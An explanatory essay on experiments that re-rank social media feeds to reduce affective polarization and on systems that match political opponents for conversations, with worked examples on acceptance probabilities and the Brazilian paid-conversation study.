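With re-ranked feeds, people spent more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post announcing the results, the team says it doesn't know why the platforms differed. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team's preregistration, lists total time across all three platforms as a main measure. On that measure, people spent about 11 seconds less a day, which isn't significant.

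The reported rise of 0.32 minutes on X probably describes only two of the five rankings. It matches the estimate for the two Jigsaw-based rankings to the second decimal place, and the reported figures for Facebook and Reddit match those rankings' estimates too. This is likely because the statistical model compares people who joined on the same day and whose treatment began on the same day. Control participants were counted as starting treatment in early September, when those two rankings began. The other three began about a month later, so few control participants could be matched with them. A plain average of the five separate estimates gives a rise of 0.13 minutes on X.

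Diverse Approval is the ranking closest to the idea of rewarding posts that opponents approve of, and it did badly. It cut time on X by half a minute a day, about a sixth of the average, and had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. The implementation may be at fault. The extension drew its replacement posts from one pool for all users, largely made up of posts from news outlets, civic organisations, governors and members of Congress. So a user who followed politics for a few favourite writers lost those writers' posts and saw posts from sources like these instead. A platform could choose bridging posts from its whole inventory and match them to each person's interests, which the extension couldn't do.

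Challenging Stereotypes had the opposite problem. People who got this ranking spent longer on X and took about 0.76 more actions there per day, such as likes and shares, on top of an average of roughly two. A platform that judged the ranking by engagement on X would have called it a success, but these people also reported worse experiences in a survey that asked whether they had learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, seen anything that affected them badly or seen content that was bad for the world.

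Add News also made users' reported experiences worse. The team suggests that news about the outgroup may be a bit disheartening even when it reduces polarization, and notes that nobody had refined the rankings through user testing beforehand.

The most promising ranking is therefore Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic. It reduced polarization by 0.042 SD with no significant loss in reported experience, and its gain on X roughly offset its losses on Facebook and Reddit. But with five rankings and so many outcomes, one ranking was likely to look good partly by luck.

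### A week with less hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a narrower experiment, which changed only how much partisan hostility a feed contained. The researchers listed eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of facts. A language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of them. Before the experiment changed their feeds, about a tenth of the posts participants saw on X met this test.

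The 1,256 participants used X through the extension for ten days in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension left their feeds unchanged. For the next seven, it pushed flagged posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it showed other participants extra flagged posts from their own political side, which raised the number they saw by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

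People who saw less hostility felt 2.11 points warmer towards the other party on the thermometer afterwards, and people who saw more felt 2.48 points colder. The margins of error are wide, and the true effect of seeing less could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 points. But the two effects were similar in size and opposite in direction, and short surveys in the feed showed the same pattern, so a fluke is less likely. Anger and sadness, measured in the feed on a 100-point scale, also fell by 4 or 5 points with less hostility and rose by about as much with more. These changes in mood had disappeared by the final survey.

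By the study's averages, participants would have seen about 17 flagged posts a day without either treatment. The first treatment removed about 15 of them and the second added about 4, yet feelings changed by a similar amount. The added posts all came from the participant's own side. A few more of those may do as much harm as removing many posts from both sides does good, but the error margins are too wide to be sure.

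Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, though they say a larger study might have detected small ones. Three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so a platform could apparently hide a lot of hostility without users missing it.

The 2.11 points are not directly comparable with the 1.5 points in the larger study. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party, while the larger study measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. That gap can narrow because people cool towards their own party, even if they feel no warmer towards their opponents.

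### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta on experiments inside Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), cited earlier for its null result on affective polarization, found that users given a chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. Some of them turned to TikTok and YouTube, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). If only one platform adopts a duller feed, its users may move to a competitor.

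*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another of the experiments, in which 23,377 Facebook users saw fewer posts from friends, pages and groups on their own political side. The share of such posts fell from 54% to 36%, but the researchers detected no change in time spent on Facebook or in any of the eight political attitudes they measured, including affective polarization. A third experiment removed reshared posts from feeds and, according to Iyer, also had no significant effect on polarization.

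Low precision probably doesn't fully explain why the Meta studies didn't detect the tiny effects that later experiments found. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more across all eight attitudes, and 0.027 SD is well below that. For affective polarization, however, the smallest effect they could expect to detect in their sample was 0.019 SD.

The Meta treatments barely reduced the hostility people saw. In the like-minded study, the control group saw 267 posts a day, and Meta's classifier labeled about eight of them uncivil. The treatment lowered that number by roughly one. Posts from politically neutral sources replaced like-minded posts more often than posts from opponents did. The treatment applied to everything a like-minded source posted, so it demoted a cousin's holiday photographs as well as their insults.

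The chronological feed is a harder case, because it cut uncivil posts on Facebook by nearly half. If those users also started with about eight a day, they saw about four fewer, a much smaller drop than the fifteen or so in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment. They also saw more political posts, and over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. These changes may have offset any benefit from seeing fewer uncivil posts.

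The effect may also depend on the platform. When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team excluded everyone who had used X in the weeks before treatment, the estimated drop in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. This is consistent with most of the effect occurring on X, but it is weak evidence because the sample was smaller.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to monitor its collaboration with Meta, said that the company "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence. He still called the studies rigorous and carefully checked.

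### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offer another possible explanation for Meta's results. The Meta team only switched the ranking off, for people who had used it for years. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier and colleagues could test switching the ranking on as well as off. They moved a random half of the people already using the chronological feed to the ranked one, and did the reverse for people already using the ranked feed.

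Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off didn't significantly change either. This seems to be because people who got the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they went back to a chronological feed. Meta's users may likewise have still been influenced by the old ranking after they moved to the chronological feed, through the accounts it had led them to follow.

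This plausibly explains why political opinions didn't move back, but it doesn't explain the results on dislike. Affective polarization barely changed when people switched feeds in either direction, even among those new to the ranking. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger wish to control what they see.

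The ranking changed many things at once, as the Meta treatments did. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations, 27% more from political activists and 21% more from entertainment accounts. More activist posts might worsen feelings about opponents, while more entertainment could leave less room for politics. Add News partly reversed the drop in news posts, which may be why it worked. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the findings complement Meta's. In his view, ranking for attention amplifies whatever holds attention on a platform at the time, and political effects are a by-product.

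### More of the other side

Two field experiments tested a simple remedy for one-sided feeds, showing people more opposing opinion whatever its tone, and reached opposite conclusions. Bail and colleagues, in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), found that it made some people more polarized. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and their hostility fell slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* puts that drop at 0.96 points on the thermometer, or 0.03 SD, close to the 0.044 SD from Add News.

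Nyhan and colleagues' experiment raised the share of posts from the other side from 21% to 28%. Participants' feelings didn't change, but they became more likely to react to each like-minded post they still saw and less likely to react to each post from the other side. An ordinary engagement ranking would use those reactions to bring the like-minded posts back, so a platform that wanted to keep the new mix would have to keep overriding its engagement predictions.

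"Opposing views" is probably too broad a category to have one effect. It includes a sober report in a newspaper Dana never reads, a senator's jibe at people like Dana, and a cyclist's rant about drivers. The better results came from news reports and from removing hostility, which suggests the kind of post matters more than which side it comes from.

None of these experiments singled out first-person accounts by ordinary members of the outgroup. The Jigsaw-based rankings gave points for personal stories no matter who told them, and much of what the other rankings inserted came from news organisations. So the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if Dana's feed regularly included the nurse.

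### How much larger the effects could be

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks its results understate what a platform could achieve. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. More than half of participants said they spent over 90 minutes a day on social media, yet the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms combined. If changing such a small part of what people see on social media narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, changing more of it might narrow the gap further.

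The low usage also makes the figures for time spent less reliable. Before treatment began, the typical participant with data for X used it on a computer for about 13 seconds a day, so the averages depend heavily on a minority of heavy users. People who do much of their scrolling on a computer may also react differently from people who scroll on a phone.

The team approached more than 250,000 people to find 9,386 who installed the extension and kept it for at least a week. Of those 9,386, 62% leaned Democratic. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people who identified with a party and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Both studies paid their participants. Their behaviour can show whether people abandon a feed that has quietly changed, but not whether anyone would choose such a feed over the usual one.

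Like the earlier feed experiments, these can't show how authors would adapt to a new ranking. The Challenge team expects politicians and journalists to tone down their hostility, but they could instead learn to express the same contempt through a personal story that scores well for compassion.

A review cited by the team found that attempts to reduce polarization shift the thermometer by 5.4 points on average, compared with 1.5 points here. Most of those attempts were single sessions, such as watching a video or talking to an opponent. The team argues that their effects tend to wear off, while a platform can change its ranking for every user at once and keep the change in place indefinitely. A small effect on tens of millions of people, renewed every time they open the app, could matter more than a large effect on a few thousand volunteers.

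The argument depends on the effect lasting for as long as the ranking does, and the evidence for that is weaker than the experiment's length suggests. The published estimate combines two follow-up surveys, so readers can't tell whether the effect grew or faded between them. About 5,700 people answered the first, just before the election, when three of the five rankings had been running for only about a month. Only 3,739 answered the second, in January.

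The team also points out that the American thermometer gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a 1.5-point drop would undo roughly two and a half years of widening. But if the drop happened only once and the gap kept widening at the same rate, it would return to its previous size in about two and a half years. For the gap to keep shrinking, the benefits would have to build on each other, with calmer readers sharing calmer posts and authors writing more of them.

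Testing that would require changing the feeds of whole communities, including the people who write the posts. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender system for Bluesky, a rival to X that lets users choose among feeds made by outsiders. If enough people in one community adopted a GreenEarth feed, researchers could see whether the people who post there changed what they wrote.

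## Choosing whom to introduce to whom

The re-ranked feeds changed which posts people read but didn't introduce anyone to anyone. Recommending a person is much harder than recommending a post. A platform can show the nurse's post to every driver in Dana's town without taking up more of the nurse's time, but it can't send all those drivers to talk to her, because she works nights and might manage one such conversation a month. She may also not want to talk to Dana, which doesn't matter if Dana only reads her post.

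### When both people have to agree

Computer scientists call it reciprocal recommendation when software recommends people to each other and succeeds only if both agree. Dating services are the familiar example. According to Jdate's *How does the matching work?*, members can message each other only after each has liked the other. Jdate also filters out inactive members, who would otherwise take up places on other people's lists without answering.

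Because both people have to accept an introduction, the best match for a user may not be the person that user most wants to meet. Suppose Dana would love to argue with the head of the local cycling campaign and is 80% likely to accept an introduction. The campaigner is tired of arguing with drivers and is only 10% likely to accept. Dana and the nurse are only mildly curious about each other, and each is 40% likely to accept. If everyone decides independently, Dana has an 8% chance of meeting the campaigner (0.8 × 0.1) and a 16% chance of meeting the nurse (0.4 × 0.4).

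A system that considered only Dana's wishes would pick the campaigner, and so would one that averaged the two probabilities (0.45 for the campaigner, 0.40 for the nurse). The campaigner would also disappoint Dana more often, because Dana would say yes and the campaigner no in 72% of cases, compared with 24% for the nurse.

Limited time creates a second problem, because giving Dana the best partner may leave someone else with a partner they are very unlikely to meet. Suppose Dana and Eli, another driver, can each meet one of two cyclists, the nurse or a courier. The table shows made-up probabilities of each pair meeting.

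| | Nurse | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 30% | 25% |
| Eli | 25% | 2% |

If the system starts with the likeliest pair, Dana gets the nurse and Eli gets the courier, for an average of 0.32 meetings. Sending Dana to the courier and Eli to the nurse gives 0.50. So the system has to choose all the pairs together, looking for the set with the highest total:

total value = sum over all introduced pairs of aᵢⱼ × aⱼᵢ × vᵢⱼ

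Here aᵢⱼ is the chance that person i would accept person j, aⱼᵢ is the chance that j would accept i, and vᵢⱼ is how worthwhile their meeting would be. Nobody may appear in more pairs than they have time for. A system can estimate the two chances from past answers to invitations. Estimating vᵢⱼ is harder because it depends on what a conversation changes, and most existing systems assume that a meeting is more valuable when the two people disagree more.

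### Why friend suggestions favour similar people

Social media platforms have recommended people for years, in lists of suggested friends or accounts to follow. In *Data Portraits and Intermediary Topics*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Baeza-Yates (2016) review the signals these systems use, such as whether two users follow the same accounts, use the same hashtags, write about the same topics or have a friend in common. All of these signals tend to select people who resemble the user, even though none is tied to a particular subject such as politics or bicycles.

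Ranking suggestions by mutual friends can leave out people from other groups. Imagine a town of 1,000 drivers and 1,000 cyclists in which everyone has 100 friends, 80 from their own group and 20 from the other, and friendships are otherwise random. Dana, a driver, then has on average 6.8 friends in common with another driver and 3.2 with a cyclist. These averages differ only about twofold, but a suggestion list shows only the people with the most mutual friends. Among the people Dana doesn't yet know, about 130 drivers and only about one cyclist have at least ten friends in common with her, so a list of the top 50 could easily contain no cyclists.

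In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021), Cinus and colleagues generated simulated social networks. They could independently set how strongly people with similar opinions tended to be linked, which sociologists call homophily, and how far the network was split into communities. Software then suggested new links, while the simulated users' opinions shifted under the influence of the people they were linked to.

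The suggestions increased echo chambers significantly, but only if the network had considerable homophily when the simulation began. If it already contained echo chambers, the suggestions made almost no difference. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) adds that the effect disappeared or reversed in networks that were already segregated, or in which people tended to link to those unlike them. Cinus and colleagues got similar results from two very different models of how opinions change, one of which lets people influence each other only if their opinions are already fairly close.

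The risk would therefore be greatest in towns where drivers and cyclists mostly befriend people in their own group but still belong to the same clubs and workplaces. Where the two groups have already stopped mixing, friend suggestions can do little to separate them further. But these results come from simulations that represent people's opinions as numbers, and real users ignore most suggestions.

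Friend suggestions could also be less one-sided than the choices people make unaided. In another study described in the survey, users were strongly inclined to absorb opinions like their own, and polarization rose less with every recommender the researchers tried than it did from those inclinations alone. The imaginary town shows how this might happen. 80% of Dana's friends are drivers, but if she picks a friend at random and then one of that friend's friends, she reaches a driver only 68% of the time. Her friends' friends are a more mixed group than her own friends, and most of the one-sidedness comes from ranking them by the number of mutual friends.

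Suggestions also send more people to those who are already popular. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, found this "rich-get-richer" effect in both the majority and the minority of their simulated networks. A minority whose members linked mainly to each other got more than its share of exposure, and one whose members linked mainly to outsiders got less. This makes ordinary suggestions less suited to bringing groups together, because the minority that gets less exposure probably contains many of the people most willing to meet the other group.

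### How My Country Talks pairs opponents

A system designed to introduce people who differ has to look for differences deliberately. Zeit Online, the website of the German weekly Die Zeit, began doing so in 2017 with the event Deutschland spricht (Germany Talks). It later turned the software into My Country Talks, a platform that organisations elsewhere can use for their own events. Nieman Lab's *In Germany, a news site is pairing up liberals and conservatives* (2018) describes the method.

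The organisers first write a few yes-or-no questions. In 2018 there were seven, including whether German city centres should be car-free. Readers come across them in news articles and answer before deciding whether to sign up. Maria Exner, then a deputy editor-in-chief of Zeit Online, thought the project succeeded partly because it asks people for their opinions before asking them to meet a stranger and talk politics.

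The choice of questions determines how many pairs are possible. If a question splits participants evenly, two people picked at random disagree on it half the time. With a split of 80 to 20 they disagree 32% of the time, and with 95 to 5 less than 10%. Before the first Norwegian event, the public broadcaster NRK had an outside institute survey the country to find its most divisive topics. One very heated topic was whether Norway should have wild wolves.

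The software then pairs people who answered several questions differently and whose postcodes are within 20 kilometres of each other. It treats all questions alike, so it could introduce Dana to someone who disagrees with her about Russia, refugees and rent but agrees with her about cyclists. Yes-or-no answers also don't show how strongly someone feels.

Each person then gets a separate message asking whether they want an introduction. If both agree, My Country Talks connects them by email, and they arrange the meeting themselves. In the early events, people whose partner declined or stopped writing didn't get another partner.

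About 12,000 people completed the first survey in 2017, and a tenth of them met that June, in 600 pairs. Three-quarters of the pairs gave positive feedback. The other 10,800 people include some who had no suitable partner nearby, some who declined, and some who only exchanged emails, but the totals don't show how many were in each group. Since 12,000 people can form at most 6,000 pairs, at least one in ten of the proposed pairs met. If both members of a pair were equally likely to go through with the meeting, each did so at least 32% of the time.

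In 2021, My Country Talks stopped holding all its conversations in Germany on one day. Each of the 14,456 participants answered nine questions, and the software immediately matched them with someone whose answers differed from theirs on as many questions as possible. My Country Talks' *Germany Talks 2021* calls this a "rolling system" and says participants could now have several partners during an election campaign. Immediate matching saves people from waiting and losing interest, but the software can only choose among those available at that moment, so it may match the nurse with Dana an hour before Eli signs up.

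Cross-border events don't require partners to live near each other. More than 59,000 people from 37 countries had signed up for Europe Talks before its fourth edition, according to My Country Talks' *What is Europe Talks?*. For a global event in 2023, the software created 1,542 pairs who were as far apart as possible in both opinion and location, according to My Country Talks' *Humankind needs to connect this way*. Such pairs suit a conversation about climate change, but Dana would be better off with a cyclist who uses the same roads.

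My Country Talks counts more than 290,000 registered participants from over 100 countries and more than 90,000 matched pairs. The software proposed these pairs, so the number of conversations is probably much lower. The totals are also out of date, because BMBF, Germany's research ministry, gave the same figure of 290,000 in 2024. Events have since taken place in Argentina, Romania, France and the Canadian province of Manitoba (Eckert, 2026, *Everyone wants us to do this again*). The 2026 German event is over, and people in France and the United Kingdom can now register for the next events (My Country Talks, *What's new?*).

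ENHANCE, an alliance of European universities, held a week of private one-to-one conversations in May 2026. According to ENHANCE's *Join the 2026 Dialogue Week!*, students and staff spent less than five minutes answering yes-or-no questions, and the organisers matched them with someone at another member university who had a different viewpoint.

StoryCorps, an American nonprofit that records conversations between ordinary people, gives participants more choice. In its One Small Step Connect programme, people receive a list of possible partners and can ask for more, according to StoryCorps' *How do I refresh my list of One Small Step Connect matches?* A list probably makes the person choosing more likely to be satisfied. But it also lets many people choose the same partner, and participants may pass over the people who differ most from them.

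### Predicting who will accept

My Country Talks looks for as much disagreement as it can find and leaves consent to the participants. A system could instead predict consent and take it into account when choosing pairs. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media*, did this for articles. They placed Twitter users on a scale from −1 to +1 according to whom they retweeted, and gave each article the average position of the people who had shared it. The estimated chance that a user would accept an article was then:

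acceptance probability = times similar users endorsed similar articles ÷ times they were exposed to them

For example, if users near −0.8 had seen 1,000 articles near +0.6 and retweeted 20 of them, the estimate would be 2%. A system that recommends people could count invitations and acceptances in the same way for each side. The two rates could differ a lot, since drivers may be keener to meet cyclists than cyclists are to meet drivers.

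The researchers tested their method just after the 2016 American election. They sent about 6,700 Twitter users a link to two articles, one chosen mainly because the user was likely to accept it and the other mainly because it opposed the user's views. Only 93 people (1.4%) gave valid answers. Of these, 51 enjoyed the first article more and 19 the second, while 57 disagreed more with the second and 22 with the first. Among these respondents, both differences were in the predicted direction. Seven people enjoyed an article that they disagreed with, which is the result Garimella and colleagues ultimately want.

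A system that maximised the number of meetings would learn to introduce people who barely disagree, while one that maximised disagreement would suggest introductions that people mostly refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's chance of accepting is 62% if the two differ on one question out of seven, and falls by eight percentage points with each further difference. With three differences, each person's chance is 46%, so both accept and meet 21% of the time. With seven, it is 14%, and they meet 2% of the time. If a meeting's value is simply the number of differences, the average value per introduction is 0.63 with three differences and 0.14 with seven. The best match for a user would then be someone they disagree with on a few questions.

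### Pairing a difference with something shared

A system might also make a large disagreement easier to accept by finding something the two people have in common. Graells-Garrido and colleagues built one that uses what they call intermediary topics, subjects such as a cuisine or a type of music that connect people with distant political views. Their software sorts the words in users' tweets into topics and links two topics if the same users write about both. The most central half of the topics in this network count as intermediary. For each pair of users, the software then calculates S, the share of their intermediary topics that they have in common, and D, the distance between the mixtures of everything they write about. The aim is to recommend people with a high S and a high D.

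The formula in the paper doesn't match that aim. With equal weight on both parts, it reads:

score = 2 × S × (1 − D) ÷ (S + (1 − D))

The term 1 − D is large when two people are close. Suppose Dana has an S of 0.6 with both the nurse and another driver, and a D of 0.7 with the nurse and 0.1 with the driver. The printed formula gives the driver 0.72 and the nurse 0.40. With D in place of 1 − D, the nurse would get 0.65 and the driver 0.17. The printed term may be a misprint, since the paper's formula for S is also inverted compared with its description in words. But if the software used the printed version, it favoured similar people after all.

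In February and March 2015, 129 Chilean Twitter users tried the system. Some got recommendations based on intermediary topics, and others were recommended the users most similar to them. The first group clicked on recommendations about a third as often and was also less likely to follow anyone. However, only seven people in the trial followed a recommended account, so the size of that second difference is unknown. The researchers suspect that profile pictures and descriptions revealed people's politics before the shared interest could have any effect.

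They also showed about half of the users the recommendations grouped in circles instead of in a plain list, and those users clicked about twelve times as much. This overstates the advantage of circles, because users had to click on a circle before they could see whom it contained.

A larger experiment was more encouraging. In *Reducing opinion polarization* (2021), Balietti, Getoor, Goldstein and Watts matched participants by how much they had in common outside politics and by whether they agreed about redistributing wealth. Each participant saw a profile of their match that highlighted what they shared, then read the match's short personal essay on redistribution. Opinions on the subject moved closer together, and people who felt close to their match shifted more towards that person's view. But the researchers couldn't assign closeness at random, and people who are easily persuaded may also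 warm to strangers easily. Participants also only read a first-person account, and nobody had to agree to a conversation.

My Country Talks has used the same idea for real conversations. Its *Connect your readers with the world* describes a version of its global event in which people answer two or three questions about their views and choose categories they identify with, such as parent, craftsperson or food enthusiast. The software looks for partners with different views who share one of these categories. Dana and the nurse might both have teenagers, which would give them something to talk about before they get to the bicycle lane.

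### When one side is larger

A scoring formula can only match people who signed up, so uneven sign-ups limit the number of mixed pairs. Suppose 800 drivers and 200 cyclists register in Dana's town, and each person has time for one conversation. The system can form at most 200 pairs of a driver and a cyclist, which leaves 600 drivers without a cyclist to talk to. If each pair has a 16% chance of meeting, as Dana and the nurse do, the event produces about 32 conversations from 1,000 sign-ups.

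Real projects have this problem in milder forms. Zeit Online knew its readership was limited, so in 2017 it approached organisations such as the German Red Cross and firefighters' associations to reach other people. Even so, many participants said afterwards that they would have liked partners who differed more from them. In 2018 it worked with a dozen other media organisations, one of which, the Schwäbische Zeitung in southern Germany, reported that its sign-ups were evenly split between left and right. StoryCorps' *How long does it take for me to be matched* says that people may wait some time for a partner with differing views, usually longer if they live outside the cities where the programme is based.

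Introducing each cyclist to four drivers in turn would give all 800 drivers an introduction. If 16% of introductions lead to a meeting, each cyclist would have about a 50% chance of at least one meeting. But cyclists would have to take part in four times as many introductions as drivers, and some cyclists would tire of explaining themselves. Groups of one cyclist and four drivers would also include everyone, but every cyclist would be outnumbered.

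The system could also pair the remaining 600 drivers on another question, such as whether the town should cap rents. If they are evenly split, they can form 300 pairs who disagree. These might be good conversations, but the drivers wouldn't learn anything about cyclists from them. For that, most of the 600 would have to rely on first-person accounts such as the nurse's post, which she only has to write once.

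## Why people decline to meet opponents and what persuades them

Matching systems depend on people accepting introductions, and most people don't. Even among the Germans who filled in the first My Country Talks survey, only a tenth accepted one. Perhaps people know from experience that talking to opponents is unpleasant, in which case a system that coaxes them into it doesn't help them. Or they may be wrong about how the conversation would go.

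In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) paid Brazilians, many of them reluctant, to talk politics by video with someone from the other side. The two Stanford researchers worked with My Country Talks and other non-profit organisations. The paper's cover date of 10 January 2025 must be a slip for 2026, because they registered the trial in August 2025 and the fieldwork ran until January 2026.

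### Putting a price on a conversation

The researchers recruited participants through Facebook and Instagram advertisements for a paid study about "Life in Brazil". The advertisements didn't mention politics, since that would have attracted people who enjoy arguing about it. More than 5,000 people completed the first full survey. Because few Brazilians identify strongly with a party, the researchers defined the outgroup as people in the other half of the left-right spectrum. About 40% of participants had no outgroup member among the five people closest to them.

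The survey then unexpectedly offered participants a 30-minute political conversation with an opponent. It measured their willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which they would agree to take part. Participants answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would talk for 100 reais and, if so, whether 50 would be enough, until the software found the lowest amount they would accept between 0 and 200 reais. People who would talk for free said how much they would pay to do so.

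Participants might exaggerate the price they would accept for a conversation in the hope of earning more, so the researchers made the offer independent of the answer. The offer was 104 reais in 99% of cases and otherwise a random amount, usually between 0 and 200. Anyone whose stated price was no higher than the offer could get a conversation and would receive the whole offer for it. Participants therefore did best by stating their true price. For example, someone whose true price was 60 reais would lose the chance to earn 104 if she claimed 110. If she claimed 20 and the random offer was 30, she might have to talk for half her true price.

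The average price of a political conversation with an opponent was 45 reais (about $8.40), more than twice the median hourly wage in the sample and twice the price of a political conversation with an ally. A non-political conversation with an opponent cost roughly 26 reais, so both the subject and the partner put people off. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes an experiment with a similar result. People wanted to avoid discussing contentious topics with someone who disagreed with them, and they weren't keen to discuss them with anyone else either.

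Participants' predictions help explain the prices. Of the participants, 63% expected a political conversation with an opponent to end in a hostile confrontation, compared with 9% for a conversation with an ally. They cared most about being respected, which over 65% ranked among the two most important outcomes of talking to an opponent. Few cared about persuading the other person.

Americans are also reluctant to talk with political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had 608 Democrats and Republicans choose between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a varying number of minutes. The software adjusted the length of the second task after each choice until the two seemed equally bad. On average, three minutes with an opponent were as unpleasant as 9.65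 minutes of thinking about death. When the opponent was a chatbot posing as a typical member of the other party, the figure was 5.06 minutes. The experiment had no condition with an ally, so some of the aversion may be to discussing immigration with any stranger.

### What happened when they talked

About 80% of the Brazilian participants were willing to have a conversation for 104 reais or less. The researchers randomly assigned half of these people to a conversation, an eighth to a video about such conversations, and three-eighths to a control group that watched a clip about cooking or travel. Those who wanted more than 104 reais had an equal chance of getting the video or the clip. The conversation paid 104 reais, and the alternatives usually paid 50.

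Researchers made the assignments only after people had logged in at their scheduled time, so that few would drop out after learning theirs. The software then randomly paired people from opposite sides. Each read a short profile of their partner, including eight political opinions, and the two talked without a moderator. Of the people assigned to a conversation, 89% stayed for the full half-hour.

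Immediately after talking, participants' feeling-thermometer ratings of the two sides were closer together than the control group's. The gap was 0.4 SD smaller, a drop of more than a quarter. Blattner and Rasocha calculate that this would reverse the past ten years' growth in hostility in Brazil. They also asked people who should receive a cash transfer. In the control group, 11% preferred giving money to a well-off ally over an opponent living in poverty, compared with 4% of those who had talked. A few of these choices determined real payments, so people had a reason to take them seriously.

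Both effects were still detectable three months later, although the effect on the thermometer shrank considerably before levelling off. If the day and month on the cover are right, the three-month results can include only people who talked by about 10 October, in roughly the first six weeks of a three-month programme.

The conversations also went much better than people had predicted, by at least 0.8 SD on all nine questions the researchers asked. The gap was 53 percentage points for whether the partner was respectful and 28 points for learning about the partner's political positions.

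American evidence suggests that people are only partly wrong to expect little from talking to opponents. In *Talking Across the Aisle* (Braghieri, Schwardmann and Tripodi, 2026), Democrats and Republicans discussed policy-relevant facts by video. They expected conversations with opponents to be less pleasant and less informative than conversations with allies. They enjoyed talking to opponents more than they had expected. But they had trouble learning from them because they didn't trust their knowledge, even though opponents had more to teach them. It would therefore be more honest to invite users to a pleasant conversation than to an informative one.

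In Brazil, hostility fell more than twice as much among people who began with above-median hostility as among the rest. If anything, the more hostile group reported slightly worse conversations and liked their partners less, but they had expected far worse. People paired at random with a more hostile opponent warmed somewhat more than those paired with a milder one.

These results don't cover the most reluctant fifth of participants, who wanted more than 104 reais to have a conversation and never had one. The sample was also unusually educated. About 62% had a university degree, compared with 25% of Brazilian adults.

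### The segregation trap

Blattner and Rasocha believe their participants were in a "segregation trap." People who dislike the other side expect conversations with its members to go badly, so they avoid them and never have the experience that would correct their expectation.

People who wrongly expect a pleasant conversation with an opponent discover their mistake when they meet, but those who wrongly expect a fight avoid the meeting and never learn that they were wrong. A population can therefore become too pessimistic about its opponents even if everyone's first guesses were right on average.

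The researchers suggest that the process could also run in reverse. A conversation that goes better than expected could make a person more willing to have another, and further conversations could reduce hostility and avoidance even more.

Their experiment supports part of this. Participants were chosen at random to talk, so the conversations themselves must have reduced hostility. The conversations also made people more optimistic about future conversations with opponents, by 0.3 standard deviations. Among the people who had been most avoidant, interest in discussing politics with opponents in daily life rose by over 40%. But people also became more interested in discussing politics with allies, so their preference for allies over opponents didn't shrink significantly.

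It is less certain that pessimism causes avoidance. Hostile people might predict a disaster because they have already decided to stay away. The video provides some evidence against this explanation. It raised interest in talking with opponents about as much as the conversations did, probably by changing what people expected, even though it didn't introduce viewers to anyone.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether participants then sought out more opponents. The follow-up surveys asked about recent conversations outside the experiment, but Blattner and Rasocha have not yet reported the answers. If participants didn't seek out more opponents, one conversation has a lasting benefit but doesn't start a cycle in which each conversation leads to another.

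Some kinds of exposure can make the trap worse. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment on Twitter in which recommending accounts from the other side made users less willing to talk to an opponent. If Dana's feed suggested that she follow the loudest cyclist in town, she might conclude that she was right to avoid cyclists.

### Paying people and choosing whom to invite

Landry and Halperin (2025), in *Intergroup Psychological Interventions*, list five ways to reach people who don't want to improve relations between groups. A programme can persuade them that the effort is worthwhile, appeal to some other motive, offer a practical benefit, put the activity into an entertaining form, or deliver it without their noticing. Re-ranking a feed uses the last method, but a system that introduces users to each other can't, because people notice when they are having a conversation.

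Payment is the simplest practical benefit, and it can cost less than relying on volunteers. Blattner and Rasocha spent about 18 reais on advertising for each person who completed the screening survey, whether or not that person would later agree to talk. Their cost formula implies that

cost per participant = 18 ÷ a + P

where a is the share of people who agree to talk and P is the payment. In the table, the 80% comes from the experiment and the other two shares are made up.

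| Payment (reais) | Share who agree | Advertising per participant (reais) | Total per participant (reais) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 120 | 120 |
| 16 | 30% | 60 | 76 |
| 104 | 80% | 22.50 | 126.50 |

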